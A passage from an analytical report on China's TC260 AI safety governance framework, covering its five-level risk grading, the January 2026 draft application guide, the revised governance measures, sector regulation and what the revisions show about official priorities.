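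TC260 gave a fuller account four months later in a consultation draft, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) ("Safety Guidelines for AI Applications: General Provisions"). Under this draft, an organisation planning to use AI first identifies its risks, using version 2.0 as the reference. It then considers the scenario's safety characteristics, the level of intelligence "and so on", and reaches a grade by *zonghe yanpan* (overall judgement). The draft has no weights, scores or decision table.

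Chinese regulators use more mechanical rules elsewhere. TC260's draft separately advises organisations to follow the graded protection scheme for information systems, which also has five levels. The standard for that scheme, GB/T 22240, sets the level by whose interests would suffer if the system failed or someone attacked it, and how badly. Limited damage to the rights of a citizen or company gives level 1, and especially serious damage to national security gives level 5. Assessors can still disagree about how bad the damage would be, but once they agree on both factors, they get the same level.

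An overall judgement has some advantages for AI because the technology changes quickly, and a fixed formula could soon produce silly results. But two assessors may agree on every fact about a system and still grade it differently.

### A worked illustration

The following example is an illustration, and its scores do not come from TC260. It concerns three systems:

- **A hobby chatbot.** A student builds it on a powerful general-purpose model to answer 200 friends' questions about board games.
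- **A hospital triage tool.** It ranks patients in one emergency department by urgency, and a nurse confirms each ranking.
- **A power grid agent.** It balances the electricity supply of one city, and can open and close switches without asking an engineer.

Suppose two assessors score each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 as the most worrying, and agree on all nine scores. One assessor uses the highest score as the grade, because a single serious danger is enough to cause a disaster. The other uses the average, rounded to the nearest whole number.

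| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Grade by highest score | Grade by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby chatbot | 1 | 3 | 1 | Considerable | Moderate |
| Triage tool | 4 | 2 | 2 | Major | Considerable |
| Grid agent | 5 | 4 | 3 | Extremely serious | Major |

The assessors rank the three systems in the same order but disagree by one level about each. Both methods have faults. The highest-score method puts almost any small project built on a strong model at "considerable" or above, so regulators would waste time on projects such as board games. Averaging can understate a serious danger when the scale is small. If a village clinic used the same triage tool, its scale score might fall to 1 and its grade to "moderate", even though a missed heart attack would be just as bad for the patient.

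Grading by the highest score and grading by the average differ most for the most advanced models before release. A new model that only its developer uses might score 5 for intelligence and 1 each for scenario and scale. Its risk would be "extremely serious" by the highest score and "moderate" by the average.

The assessors would probably not agree on the nine scores either. For the triage tool, one might score the scenario as medical advice because a nurse makes the final decision. The other might score it as a medical decision because a nurse with forty people waiting will accept most rankings without much thought. Both scores are reasonable, and the answer depends partly on how busy the department is.

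Assessors would disagree about the grid agent's intelligence and scale. It may be unable to hold a conversation or solve a problem outside its network, which suggests a low score for intelligence, yet it acts alone all day. It is a single installation with one customer, the grid company, but millions of residents depend on it, so its scale would be small if assessors count customers and large if they count residents.

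Assessors could disagree even about how to grade the chatbot. It has 200 users, but the model behind it may serve 50 million people through other products. A fault in that model would affect all of them at once, which is the inherited-defect problem that version 2.0 raises about open-source models. An assessor grading the risk might count those other users, whom an assessor grading the application would ignore.

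### What follows from a grade

The European Union's AI Act has four risk levels and prohibits practices in the highest, which DLA Piper calls "unacceptable". SESEC says grading in version 2.0 allows "more targeted safety measures", but does not say which measures apply to which of the five levels.

Under TC260's draft guidelines of January 2026, an application's grade mainly affects the organisations that build, deploy or run it. Each should undergo an assessment of its "capability maturity" in AI safety, meaning how well developed its skills and procedures are. Its maturity level must be at least as high as the application's grade. An organisation that falls short must improve or be replaced by another.

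Under this rule, if the triage tool in the illustration is graded "major", the fourth of the five risk levels, both its developer and the hospital that runs it would need a maturity level of 4. If it is graded "considerable", they would need only level 3. A small company with a good product might be able to sell it if it is graded "considerable" but not if it is graded "major".

The rule also does not ban applications with the highest risk grade. A grid agent graded "extremely serious" could go ahead if everyone responsible for building and running it had the highest level of maturity. The draft asks organisations to judge at the outset whether an AI application is necessary and reasonable. They could abandon a project at that point, but no grade requires them to.

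The maturity rule does not cover suppliers of training data or ordinary users, although the draft recognises that both have a role. Omitting data suppliers leaves a gap, since a competent developer can still receive poisoned data. The draft addresses that danger separately by asking developers to check where their data comes from.

Beyond the maturity rule, the grade has little visible effect. The draft's later advice varies with what the AI does and where it runs. For example, testers check a text generator for illegal or false output, and a machine that moves for unplanned collisions. None of this advice covers what extra testing a "major" application needs compared with a "moderate" one. The drafters may have expected organisations to work that out when choosing safety measures, after setting the grade.

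Version 2.0 sensibly grades risk first and then sets safeguards in response, so an operator cannot argue that its grid agent is low-risk just because it has an emergency switch.

The draft is weaker on who checks the grade. It applies to organisations in every industry and is only a reference for regulators and outside testers, so in practice each organisation grades its own application. A company with level 3 maturity therefore has an obvious reason to rate its product's risk as "considerable" and no higher. If the company recorded how it scored each factor, a regulator could at least examine the reasoning later.

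Grades can also become outdated. The draft provides for safety tests every year and after a serious incident or a significant change in scenario, level of intelligence or scale of service. If the tests show that the safeguards no longer work, the operator goes back to the planning stage, where grading takes place. But nothing in this procedure requires a new grade if the system passes, so the hobby chatbot could grow from 200 users to a million and keep the grade its owner chose when it was small.

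### The role of sector regulators

Version 2.0 leaves much of the detail to sector regulators. Sheehan and Singer report that it calls on them to adopt the grading system and adapt it in their own standards and rules.

This division of work makes sense because sector regulators have specialist knowledge that TC260 lacks. A health regulator knows how often triage nurses make mistakes without AI, and an energy regulator knows how long a city can manage without power. They could use that knowledge to replace a vague factor with something an inspector can check, such as the number of emergency patients a tool ranks each day.

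TC260 has begun to organise its own guidance this way. The draft guidelines cover all industries, and a series of sector documents will add to them. Organisations are meant to follow both. Bodies from several sectors have already helped draft the general document, including data or information centres under the health, education and emergency management ministries and two of China's largest state banks.

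The main danger is that regulators in different sectors come to define the levels differently. A banking regulator might define "major" by the amount of money at risk and a health regulator by the number of patients. Each definition could be reasonable, but the government could no longer compare the two sectors or decide which needed more inspectors. A company that sold the same AI agent to banks and hospitals might also need two maturity levels for it.

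General-purpose chatbots do not belong to any one sector, so the CAC is their natural regulator. In December 2025 it published draft measures on human-like AI services. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services* describes them as "tiered", with oversight that varies by risk. The draft required pop-up reminders for users who showed signs of overdependence. None of TC260's three factors would capture how a particular person is behaving, so the CAC was already using a more specific idea of risk than the framework's.

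### The national standard

On 25 September 2025, ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. SESEC gives the standard's title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The reference to methods is promising, because the framework's own scale most needs a grading method.

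The draft guidelines of January 2026 are again the best evidence of the standard's content. In a note on grading, TC260 refers readers to the national standards on classification and grading of AI applications and lists the same five levels as version 2.0. The draft also still uses all three factors, naming scenario and intelligence in the instruction on grading and adding scale in the instruction on when to test again. TC260 therefore seems to have planned, at least at that stage, to keep both the levels and the factors. The words "and so on" would still allow the drafters of the standard to add factors.

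The note gives no number for the grading standard, whereas the draft cites finished standards on training data, labelling and computing platforms by number, so the grading standard was probably unfinished in January. On 18 July 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety met at the Shanghai AI Laboratory to discuss key national standards and safety rules for several industries. According to Sina's report of the meeting, *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) ("AI Safety Standards in Six Fields Soon to Open for Public Comment"), standards for six fields would soon be open for comment. It is unclear whether the grading standard has reached that stage.

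TC260's safety requirements for generative AI took from 2023 to April 2025 to go from a draft to a national standard. At a similar pace, the grading standard would appear in 2027.

TC260 kept risk grading in version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2026. In the English text, the appendix titled "The grading principles for AI safety risks" takes up four pages, and the next appendix, on managing the risks of AI agents, takes up fourteen.

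## How the safety measures and guidelines were rewritten

In version 2.0, TC260 arranged its safety guidelines by stage of the AI life cycle: development, deployment, operation and use. Version 1.0 had arranged them by audience, with separate lists for developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public. SESEC reports that TC260 revised this whole part of the framework. TC260 changed the governance measures less, and most of them date from version 1.0. Four months later, it issued more exacting instructions in its draft guide on the safe application of AI.

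### From groups of people to stages of work

The old arrangement suited readers who belonged to a single group, such as members of the public, who could read six guidelines and ignore the other 29. It worked less well for organisations with several roles. For example, a hospital might download an open-source model, adapt it to its own records and run it on its own servers. Under version 1.0 the hospital is a user in a key area, and the nine guidelines for such users cover matters like passwords, backups, audits and human control. The advice on testing a model is in the developers' list, which the hospital might never read.

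Version 2.0 arranges the guidelines by stage, so the hospital can follow them through its project, from adapting the model to everyday use. Deployment benefits most, because version 1.0 had no list for whoever installs a system. SESEC expects the change to leave fewer gaps and to match how companies build products.

In the 2024 text, TC260 had already written that risks exist at every stage from design to maintenance, and it gave 35 guidelines as well as the risks. Version 2.0 uses this idea of a life cycle to organise the advice. Jiang describes the revision as a move from "a static list of risks" to a method covering the full life cycle, which is unfair to the 2024 text.

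The stages also resemble the old groups, since developers do most of the development, service providers do most of the operating, and users use the product. Only users in key areas lose their own list, although the advice for them may have moved to the stage on use. TC260's version 3.0 has four similar stages. The one on use takes up about four pages of the English text, and the one on developing models takes up about three.

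### Version rollback, logs and third-party tools

The table follows three duties from version 1.0 to the January 2026 draft guide to show what changed. Its examples from version 2.0 come from Geopolitechs.

| Duty | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Draft guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version rollback | Developers can return a commercial product to an earlier version | A mechanism for this, under development | Organisations plan it at the outset and can use it in a major incident |
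| Logging | Users in key areas record the AI decisions they reject | Logging, under operation | Organisations record key decisions and operations |
| Checking third-party tools | A technical measure on tracking and repairing flaws in software and hardware | Checks for vulnerabilities, under deployment | Tools have no known vulnerability that is both unrepaired and exploitable |

The provision on rolling back a product barely changed between the two versions of the framework. In 2024, TC260 mentioned rollback alongside version and dataset management, as part of routine good practice. The draft guide makes its purpose clearer by grouping it with emergency shutdown and one-click takeover as ways to limit harm in extreme situations.

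Rollback requires someone to keep the old model, its settings and the software it needs. A hospital that uses a model over the internet cannot do this, because only the company running the model has the earlier version. It makes sense to build in rollback during development, but staff will need it during operation, often in a hurry. The draft guide includes it in both the planning stage and the emergency plan.

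The guidance on logging changed more. Version 1.0 advised service providers to monitor risks in real time and users in key areas to audit their systems, both of which are difficult without records. But the only operating records it specifically called for were of cases where people had overruled the AI. A general log would also include the decisions people accepted, which are more likely to have caused harm.

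The draft guide adds a record of the organisation's choices, including which model it selected, where its data came from and how it deployed the system. If a triage tool starts to miss heart attacks, the system's log may show when the errors began, and the record of choices may show that someone switched to a cheaper model the week before.

The check on third-party tools now takes place during deployment. The 2024 measure asked organisations to track flaws continually and repair them promptly, but set no deadline. A check during deployment comes before the public uses the system, when a delay does less damage. The draft guide also gives a condition that an inspector can test. The check cannot catch undiscovered flaws, so TC260 also asks organisations to keep tracking vulnerabilities afterwards.

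### Who is responsible at each stage

Every guideline in version 1.0 names who should act, as in "Developers should" or "Service providers should". SESEC and Geopolitechs describe the version 2.0 guidelines by stage and do not report whether each item also names a responsible party. If the items name only a stage, responsibility could be unclear. One deployment may involve the company that trained the model, another that adapted it, a cloud provider and the customer, and each might assume that one of the others had checked the tools.

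TC260's draft guide also defines four roles. Data providers supply the data for training and operation, builders create or adapt the system and install it, operators run it, and users act on its results. Each application should also have a "first responsible person" for its safety and a system of responsibility that covers every stage. This is clearer than a list of stages alone, but the draft does not specify which organisation that person should come from when one company builds the application and another operates it.

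The draft also acknowledges that responsibility for AI failures is hard to establish because models hallucinate and their decisions are difficult to explain. For applications that could injure people, it encourages organisations to arrange unconditional relief in advance. Victims of a serious accident would then get help at once, without having to prove fault or wait for, for example, a model developer and a hospital to settle a long dispute. The draft does not require such relief or specify an amount or source of funding.

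### Whether version 2.0 is more detailed

Version 1.0 had 35 measures, so Geopolitechs's count of over 30 in version 2.0 does not support its claim that the new guidelines are much more detailed. Even a longer list would be weak evidence of more detail, because a drafter can split one duty into several measures.

Geopolitechs' own six examples are a better test. They are rollback, logging, tool checks, watermarks on AI output, and advice to users against entering sensitive data and against relying too much on AI. The 2024 guidelines include rollback and the advice on sensitive data in much the same form, and have partial precedents for the other four. For instance, TC260 had asked for labels on AI output and had warned about excessive use by minors, but not by other users.

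SESEC also finds the new recommendations "specific and detailed", which seems right for deployment and operation. A duty to check tools before launch is easier to follow than the 2024 guidelines' duty for users in key areas to improve supply-chain security. But version 1.0 was quite specific in places. For example, it called for multi-factor authentication, which is easy to verify. Geopolitechs therefore exaggerates a moderate improvement when it contrasts a "declaration" with an "instruction manual".

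The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes version 2.0 in more restrained terms, as "structured guidance" on risks and countermeasures across development and deployment.

### The ten governance measures

The next table compares the ten governance measures in version 1.0 with the version 2.0 measures reported by Geopolitechs, Sheehan and Singer, and other commentators.

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Status |
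|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiered management, with registration of some systems | Five risk levels, which sector regulators should adapt | Expanded |
| 2. Tracing of AI services and labels on output | Traceability of AI-generated content | Kept |
| 3. Rules on data security and personal information | Possibly part of a broader legal framework | Unclear |
| 4. Responsible development, including ethical review | Ethical review | Kept |
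| 5. Supply-chain security | Open-source and supply-chain security | Expanded |
| 6. Research on explainability | Explainability, reported as a technical measure | Unclear |
| 7. Shared threat information and emergency plans | Shared risk databases, and emergency response to loss of control | Expanded |
| 8. Training of specialists | Not among the reported measures | Unclear |
| 9. Public education, self-regulation and complaints | The same three | Kept |
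| 10. International cooperation | Cooperation, with a new aim of consensus on trustworthy AI | Expanded |
| Testing by risk level, as part of measure 1 | An AI safety assessment system | Expanded |
| No separate measure | A legal framework for AI | New as a separate item |

The table marks no measures as dropped. Geopolitechs gives a short list of topics, and a measure missing from it may belong to a broader heading. In version 3.0, TC260 grouped all its governance measures under five headings, so a change in the headings is weak evidence of what the drafters removed.

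Two of these measures were largely in version 1.0 already, though Geopolitechs presents them as advances. It says version 2.0 goes further by promoting global rules through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, but item 5.10 of version 1.0 names all four. It also says version 2.0 brings the general public into governance through safety awareness, complaint channels and industry self-regulation, but all three are in item 5.9 of version 1.0.

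**Safety assessment.** Sheehan and Singer find the call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" particularly notable. In 2024 TC260 had already proposed a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, but only in one sentence of the measure on tiered management. The recommendation has since become more prominent. Sheehan and Singer say it matters because China hopes that standards and evaluations will make AI safer without burdensome new regulation. Standards and evaluations can be updated often, and regulators can write them with the companies that know the technology.

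This works only if the tests measure the right things. Sheehan and Singer note that more Chinese organisations are evaluating AI safety, but that the science of measurement is immature everywhere and China trails the United States in evaluating frontier risks. A weak test could be worse than none if officials treated a pass as proof of safety.

**Open source and the supply chain.** Version 1.0 presented open-source technology as a remedy for supply problems, and version 2.0 also treats it as something to secure. A company that uses an open-source framework need not worry about an export ban, but it may install a flaw that an outsider planted.

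The draft guide advises organisations that build on open-source resources to follow the licence, audit the code and frameworks they use, and repair any vulnerabilities they find. Auditing a model's parameters is much harder than auditing code, because nobody can find hidden behaviour by reading billions of numbers.

**Shared risk databases.** Version 1.0 called for a mechanism for reporting and sharing information on risks and threats. The databases in version 2.0 would add a lasting record that companies could search before choosing a model. Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 also calls for sharing information about emerging threats with other countries. Companies may hesitate to contribute because reporting a flaw can help attackers and embarrass the developer. Geopolitechs' summary does not specify who would run the databases or who could see them.

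**Ethics review.** In 2024, TC260 called for ethical review standards and advised developers to carry out reviews, consult experts and listen to public opinion. Version 2.0 keeps ethical review as a policy tool. Under the draft guide, an organisation should weigh the ethical, economic and social effects of an application before any development begins, and one of the guide's principles is to avoid adopting AI blindly. An early review is more likely to change the outcome because the organisation has spent little money on the project.

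**Traceability.** Hong Yanqing wrote in his commentary, which Jiang reports, that version 2.0 emphasises labelling and traceability in line with American and European approaches. Under the draft guide, operators of services that can influence public opinion should routinely label AI content according to a compulsory national standard, and can check on a public platform that the labels work.

### Deepfake detection in government and the courts

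According to Jiang, version 2.0 calls for deepfake detection tools in settings such as government information disclosure and the collection of judicial evidence. Staff would use them to verify the source of suspicious material and cross-check information that a large model may have generated.

One of the clearer additions in version 2.0 concerns tools for detecting forged material. TC260 called for research on these tools in 2024, and in 2025 it named places where officials should use them. This is sensible because forged material does more damage once an authority has accepted it. People have little reason to doubt a video that a ministry has published, and a court may convict someone based on a recording.

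Detection tools make mistakes, so their results need cross-checking. Suppose a court receives 1,000 recordings, 20 of them forged. A tool that catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings would flag 18 forgeries and 49 genuine recordings. Nearly three quarters of the flagged recordings would be genuine, and two forgeries would go undetected. A judge who treated the tool's result as final would reject a lot of good evidence. Using the result only to decide which recordings need a closer look would avoid this, but take more time.

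### The January 2026 draft guide

The draft guide is for organisations in any industry that build or use AI. Its drafting group included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and Kuaishou, as well as CNCERT/CC.

The draft takes its definitions of "agent", "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning" from version 2.0. The drafters divided the life cycle more finely, into seven stages:

1. planning
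2. design and development
3. verification
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuing evaluation
7. retirement

Verification depends on what the application does. For a system that makes major decisions, testers should check whether its reasoning is explainable, whether its decisions hold up when someone interferes with the input, and whether it contains a backdoor. If the results fall slightly short, the developer adjusts the model and tests it again, but if they fall far short, the project returns to design. The draft does not define the difference between the two, so a company facing a launch date may be tempted to classify most failures as slight.

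The deployment advice depends on where the system runs. On a public cloud, the organisation should encrypt its data, isolate its software from other customers' software and keep logs for audits. An organisation using its own servers needs firewalls, intrusion detection and strict access controls. On a phone or other device, user data should in principle stay on the device. If the data has to leave, the organisation should get the user's consent first and assess the effect on privacy.

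During operation, a service that can influence public opinion should have enough content monitors for the size of its audience. This measure serves Chinese content control as much as technical safety. Where machines work near people, operators should provide a manual off switch that is easy to reach.

The committee has expanded its advice on retiring AI products since 2024. Version 1.0 gave the subject half a sentence, on handling user data properly. Under the draft, an organisation should assess the effects of withdrawal, help users move to another service before it stops, and destroy the model files and training data so that nobody can restore them. Without help moving, a hospital could suddenly lose its triage tool.

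The draft contains few figures and refers readers to other standards for details. Much of its advice on training data and generated content points to the national standard for generative AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's translators say in a note to that standard that it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. That doubt applies even more to the draft because it is voluntary.

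### Rules for banks and guidance for courts

On 18 June 2026, China's financial regulator went further than TC260 can by issuing guidance on AI for banks and insurers. Mondaq's *《银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见》解读* (2026) ("The Guiding Opinions on Safe AI in Banking and Insurance Explained") explains the guidance for insurance companies. Institutions must manage AI from needs analysis to withdrawal, much as in TC260's life cycle. The article does not trace the guidance to the framework, and the regulator may have drawn on other sources too.

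Several of the duties closely match those in the framework and the draft guide, and the guidance names a body to carry them out. A board committee is responsible for AI. The risk management committee must approve high-risk uses, such as generative AI in lending or insurance claims. Institutions must keep a register of their open-source software and scan it for vulnerabilities. For important decisions that affect customers, they must provide human review and keep the original data and a record of the reasoning. The guidance also makes whoever uses the AI responsible, so a bank cannot simply blame its supplier.

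Courts have to divide responsibility between several parties. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, which Mondaq reproduces in *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026) ("China's Supreme Court Issues Opinions on AI Disputes"). The articles distinguish developers, providers and users, as TC260 did in 2024. When liability depends on fault, judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control that harm.

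Under these opinions, records like those in the draft guide could decide a case. A developer that denies infringement may need to disclose the sources of its training data and produce records of the training process. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over key electronic data it holds, the court may draw an adverse inference. A company that ignored TC260's advice on logging would not break the law by doing so, but it might have trouble defending itself in a later lawsuit.

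## What the revision shows about official priorities

Commentators broadly agree that version 2.0 pays more attention to extreme risks than version 1.0 did, but they disagree about what this shows about the government's aims. The five-level scale grades risk by how people use a system, so it doesn't show whether officials worry more about political rumours or about a model that copies itself. China's actions over the following fifteen months are a better guide to officials' priorities.

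### Competing readings

Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the boldest claim, that the revision is a "major leap" towards human control. In his commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang reports, he also says the framework should guard a bottom line of national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He says the drafters went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", the struggle over public opinion. The new governance principle and the appendix on trustworthy AI support his account. But Chinese AI policy had served national security and social stability for years, so only the concern for humanity's survival is new. The CAC also had an interest in publishing favourable commentary on a project it had guided.

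Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology also stresses extreme risks, and adds that the new version brings China closer to international norms. He told Jiang that China was responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". If the drafters wrote about human survival partly because foreign governments and scientists were already doing so, the passage is somewhat weaker evidence of what worries officials in Beijing.

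Geopolitechs describes the revision as turning a declaration into an instruction manual, and it focuses more on what the CAC can do with the document than on what officials believe. It also gives a reason to treat Wang's and Hong's accounts with care. It says that Chinese academics and prominent commentators argue intensely about AI governance, but that the government has become much more cautious and many of these debates seem to have had little influence on policy.

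Sheehan and Singer take a position between these. They think the attention to open-source models, weapons and loss of control is a real attempt to consider large-scale risks early. But they point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they expect content control to remain the priority. They judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions. They hope that detailed work on countermeasures will give substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

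The official position, as Lin describes it in Science and Technology Daily, is that China wants a model of governance that advances security and innovation "in equal measure". In *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) are franker. They find that development has become the main theme of national AI policies around the world since 2025, while safety has lost some prominence. They list version 2.0 among China's efforts to build its AI capabilities, alongside the AI Plus plan and the technology strategy in the new five-year plan, and treat it as the institutional part of a development policy.

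Several of these readings can be true at once, since a practical manual can also cover extreme risks. But Wang's view that human control has become the core objective conflicts with Sheehan and Singer's view that it is a new priority ranked below others.

### Chinese agencies or foreign governments

Which of these readings is right depends partly on the framework's audience. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreign governments, the passages on loss of control may be there to make China look responsible. If it wrote for Chinese agencies and companies, they are more likely to reflect what experts believe and to become standards.

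Hong's commentary suggests that the framework is meant for foreign readers, since he presents it as a "China solution" for the rest of the world. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic. They point out that China could have presented version 2.0 to every government at the United Nations General Assembly a week after the release, but instead launched an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" there. They describe the initiative as a rather vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does. They think the framework lets China lead by example, but they find no preparation in it for a specific international agreement.

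China has continued to write separate documents for foreigners. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) ("Controlling Agents: The Conference Looks for a Way to Govern Them") describes three that it issued at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. They are an action plan for cooperation on AI development, a proposal for common international standards so that AI agents can work together, and a plan for international governance of AI ethics that refers to existing United Nations agreements. This fits Geopolitechs' 2025 prediction that the CAC would concentrate on its domestic system and leave diplomacy to the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

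On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, journalists asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about warnings from American AI researchers that the technology could kill humanity. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), Guo cited the new framework and said Beijing took seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, which are two of the framework's three classes of risk.

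Parts of version 3.0 also make little sense as advice to a company. According to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's Chilling Warning on AI Risk"), a Korean commentary, the principles of trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, which are of little use to a hospital buying a triage tool.

The evidence still favours reading the revision as driven mainly by domestic priorities, because so much of the framework is advice to Chinese organisations. Diplomats can cite it abroad even if they had no part in shaping it.

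### What a voluntary text by many authors can show

The CAC guided all three versions, so its officials presumably accepted everything in them. That makes the framework good evidence of what people inside the Chinese system may openly treat as a risk. An engineer at a state institute who wants to test whether models resist shutdown can now cite an official document that recommends such tests. The framework also shows which problems the contributing laboratories, companies and agencies knew about, and where new standards are likely.

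The revision is weak evidence of what leaders would give up to reduce a risk, because adding an entry to a voluntary list requires almost no sacrifice. A large drafting group also tends to produce a long list, since each institution has its own concern and little reason to object to anyone else's. A paragraph on self-replicating AI could have come from a single determined laboratory or from an instruction at the top of the CAC, and readers cannot tell which from the finished text. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since the drafters may have thought that another law already covered the subject.

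Official priorities become visible when they require someone to give up time or money, such as when a company has to delay a model because it failed a safety test or a ministry has to hire inspectors.

Statements by individual leaders help a little, because they have to choose what to mention first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* ("State Security Minister Lists Six Major Risks of AI") gives his six risks in order:

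1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the political system and ideological security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Secrets leak, for instance when Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI use export controls, closed models and control of standards to hold others back.
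5. Laws, ethical principles and systems of governance fall behind the technology.
6. AI changes the nature of war.

Most of these dangers have close counterparts in the framework. Version 1.0 already covered ideological security, cyberattacks, leaks of internal information and foreign export restrictions. But HK01's summary does not mention AI escaping human control or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the danger Chen puts first is political content.

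This supports Sheehan and Singer more than Wang, but it is only one minister's list, and the head of a security service can be expected to put enemies and secrets first. Xi Jinping, who is more senior, had called two months earlier for AI to remain under human control, which supports Wang more. But that call was a single sentence in a speech to an international conference, and Chinese leaders had used similar language at such conferences since 2023.

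### The amended Cybersecurity Law

Legislation is a firmer test of official priorities. On 28 October 2025, six weeks after version 2.0 and twelve days after Sheehan and Singer published their analysis, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended China's Cybersecurity Law to include a provision on AI for the first time. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the new Article 20, the state supports basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes training data and computing infrastructure. The state is also to improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promote the use and healthy development of AI. A second paragraph supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

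Article 20 gives tasks to the state. It does not require developers to test models, keep logs or install off switches, and a company cannot break it as it can break the labelling rules. The same amendment raised fines for breaches of other cybersecurity duties, so legislators were willing to be strict where duties already existed. Article 20 does give the CAC and other agencies a basis in national law for later rules on assessing AI risks, which a technical document from a standards committee could not provide.

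The sentence puts research, data and computing power first, then ethics and safety, and ends with the promotion of AI. The article does not mention loss of control, weapons or open-source models. The order and the omissions support Sheehan and Singer's judgement that development outweighs safety, although an article this short was never likely to list particular dangers.

### What became binding and what stayed advice

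The next table shows how far China had taken some of the main concerns in version 2.0 by late 2026.

| Concern | Furthest step | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or politically sensitive output | Rules on generative AI from 2023, with a recommended national standard from 2025 | Yes, under the 2023 rules |
| AI content that people mistake for real | Labelling rules and a compulsory standard, in force since September 2025 | Yes |
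| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | Rules in force since July 2026 | Yes |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | Policy opinions of May 2026 | No |
| Falling demand for labour | A draft State Council opinion of October 2026 | No |
| Wider ethical harms | TC260's ethics guideline of May 2026 | No |
| Weapons knowledge, malicious open models, loss of control | Advice in the framework | No rule specific to these AI risks reported |

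Two of the three binding entries predate version 2.0, so the revision cannot have caused them. The rules on human-like AI came later, but the CAC published its draft only three months after the framework, and its officials had probably begun work before version 2.0 appeared. As with labelling a year before, the framework seems to have been an early sign of a rule the regulator already had in mind. It is therefore most useful for forecasting rules on subjects the CAC regulates.

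All three binding entries concern what a service shows or says to the public. Sheehan and Singer predicted this, but the rules do more than "content control" in the political sense. Labels also help people recognise fraud, and the companion chatbot rules protect lonely users from harm that has little to do with politics. The CAC regulates online services and has acted fastest on risks that reach people through them. A rule on testing unreleased models would extend its work to laboratories, where it would need different skills and meet more resistance from companies.

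Agents are an intermediate case. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued opinions on the proper use and innovative development of AI agents. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* ("Risk Prevention and Compliance for AI Agents under the New Rules") says the opinions set out principles, minimum safety requirements and a system for classifying and grading agents. It calls them a policy document, but one that shows where regulators are going. It also warns companies that existing law may already make them liable when an agent goes wrong. For example, a customer service agent meant only to look up orders might issue refunds because someone gave it too much access, and the company could then face claims for breach of contract or for failing to set reasonable limits.

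The ethics guideline remained further from being law. The World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of it as a "principle-based and reference technical document". According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, the guideline creates no new rules and summarises existing law and common practice, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies.

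There are several possible reasons why China has no binding rules on extreme risks. Officials may care less about these risks than the framework suggests. They may also think that nobody yet knows how to write a good rule, which is reasonable when experts still disagree about how to test for loss of control. Yao Xu and colleagues say the leading AI countries, including China and the United States, want to avoid legislating too early and restricting their own innovators. China has instead regulated AI one use at a time, from recommendation algorithms to human-like chatbots. That method works much better for products people already use than for dangers that might first appear inside a developer's laboratory.

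### Version 3.0

TC260 published a further version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week. Xinhua lists two bodies under the CAC among the drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Data and Technology Support Centre. The structure is similar to that of earlier versions, and the framework still includes the principle on preventing loss of control, as the last of five.

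The largest change concerns agents. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told CCTV News that since late 2025 AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Version 3.0 therefore lists the risks of agents separately, along with those of embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical body). He calls this a structural change. Earlier digital technology mostly copied the physical world into computers, whereas an agent's actions on a computer can cause harm outside it.

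OhmyNews compares a new appendix on managing agents to a personnel department. Each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve its high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and shuts down any running processes. This is more precise than version 2.0's call for human control at "critical stages". Organisations still have to decide which operations are high-risk, but an auditor can check whether a retired agent's credentials still work.

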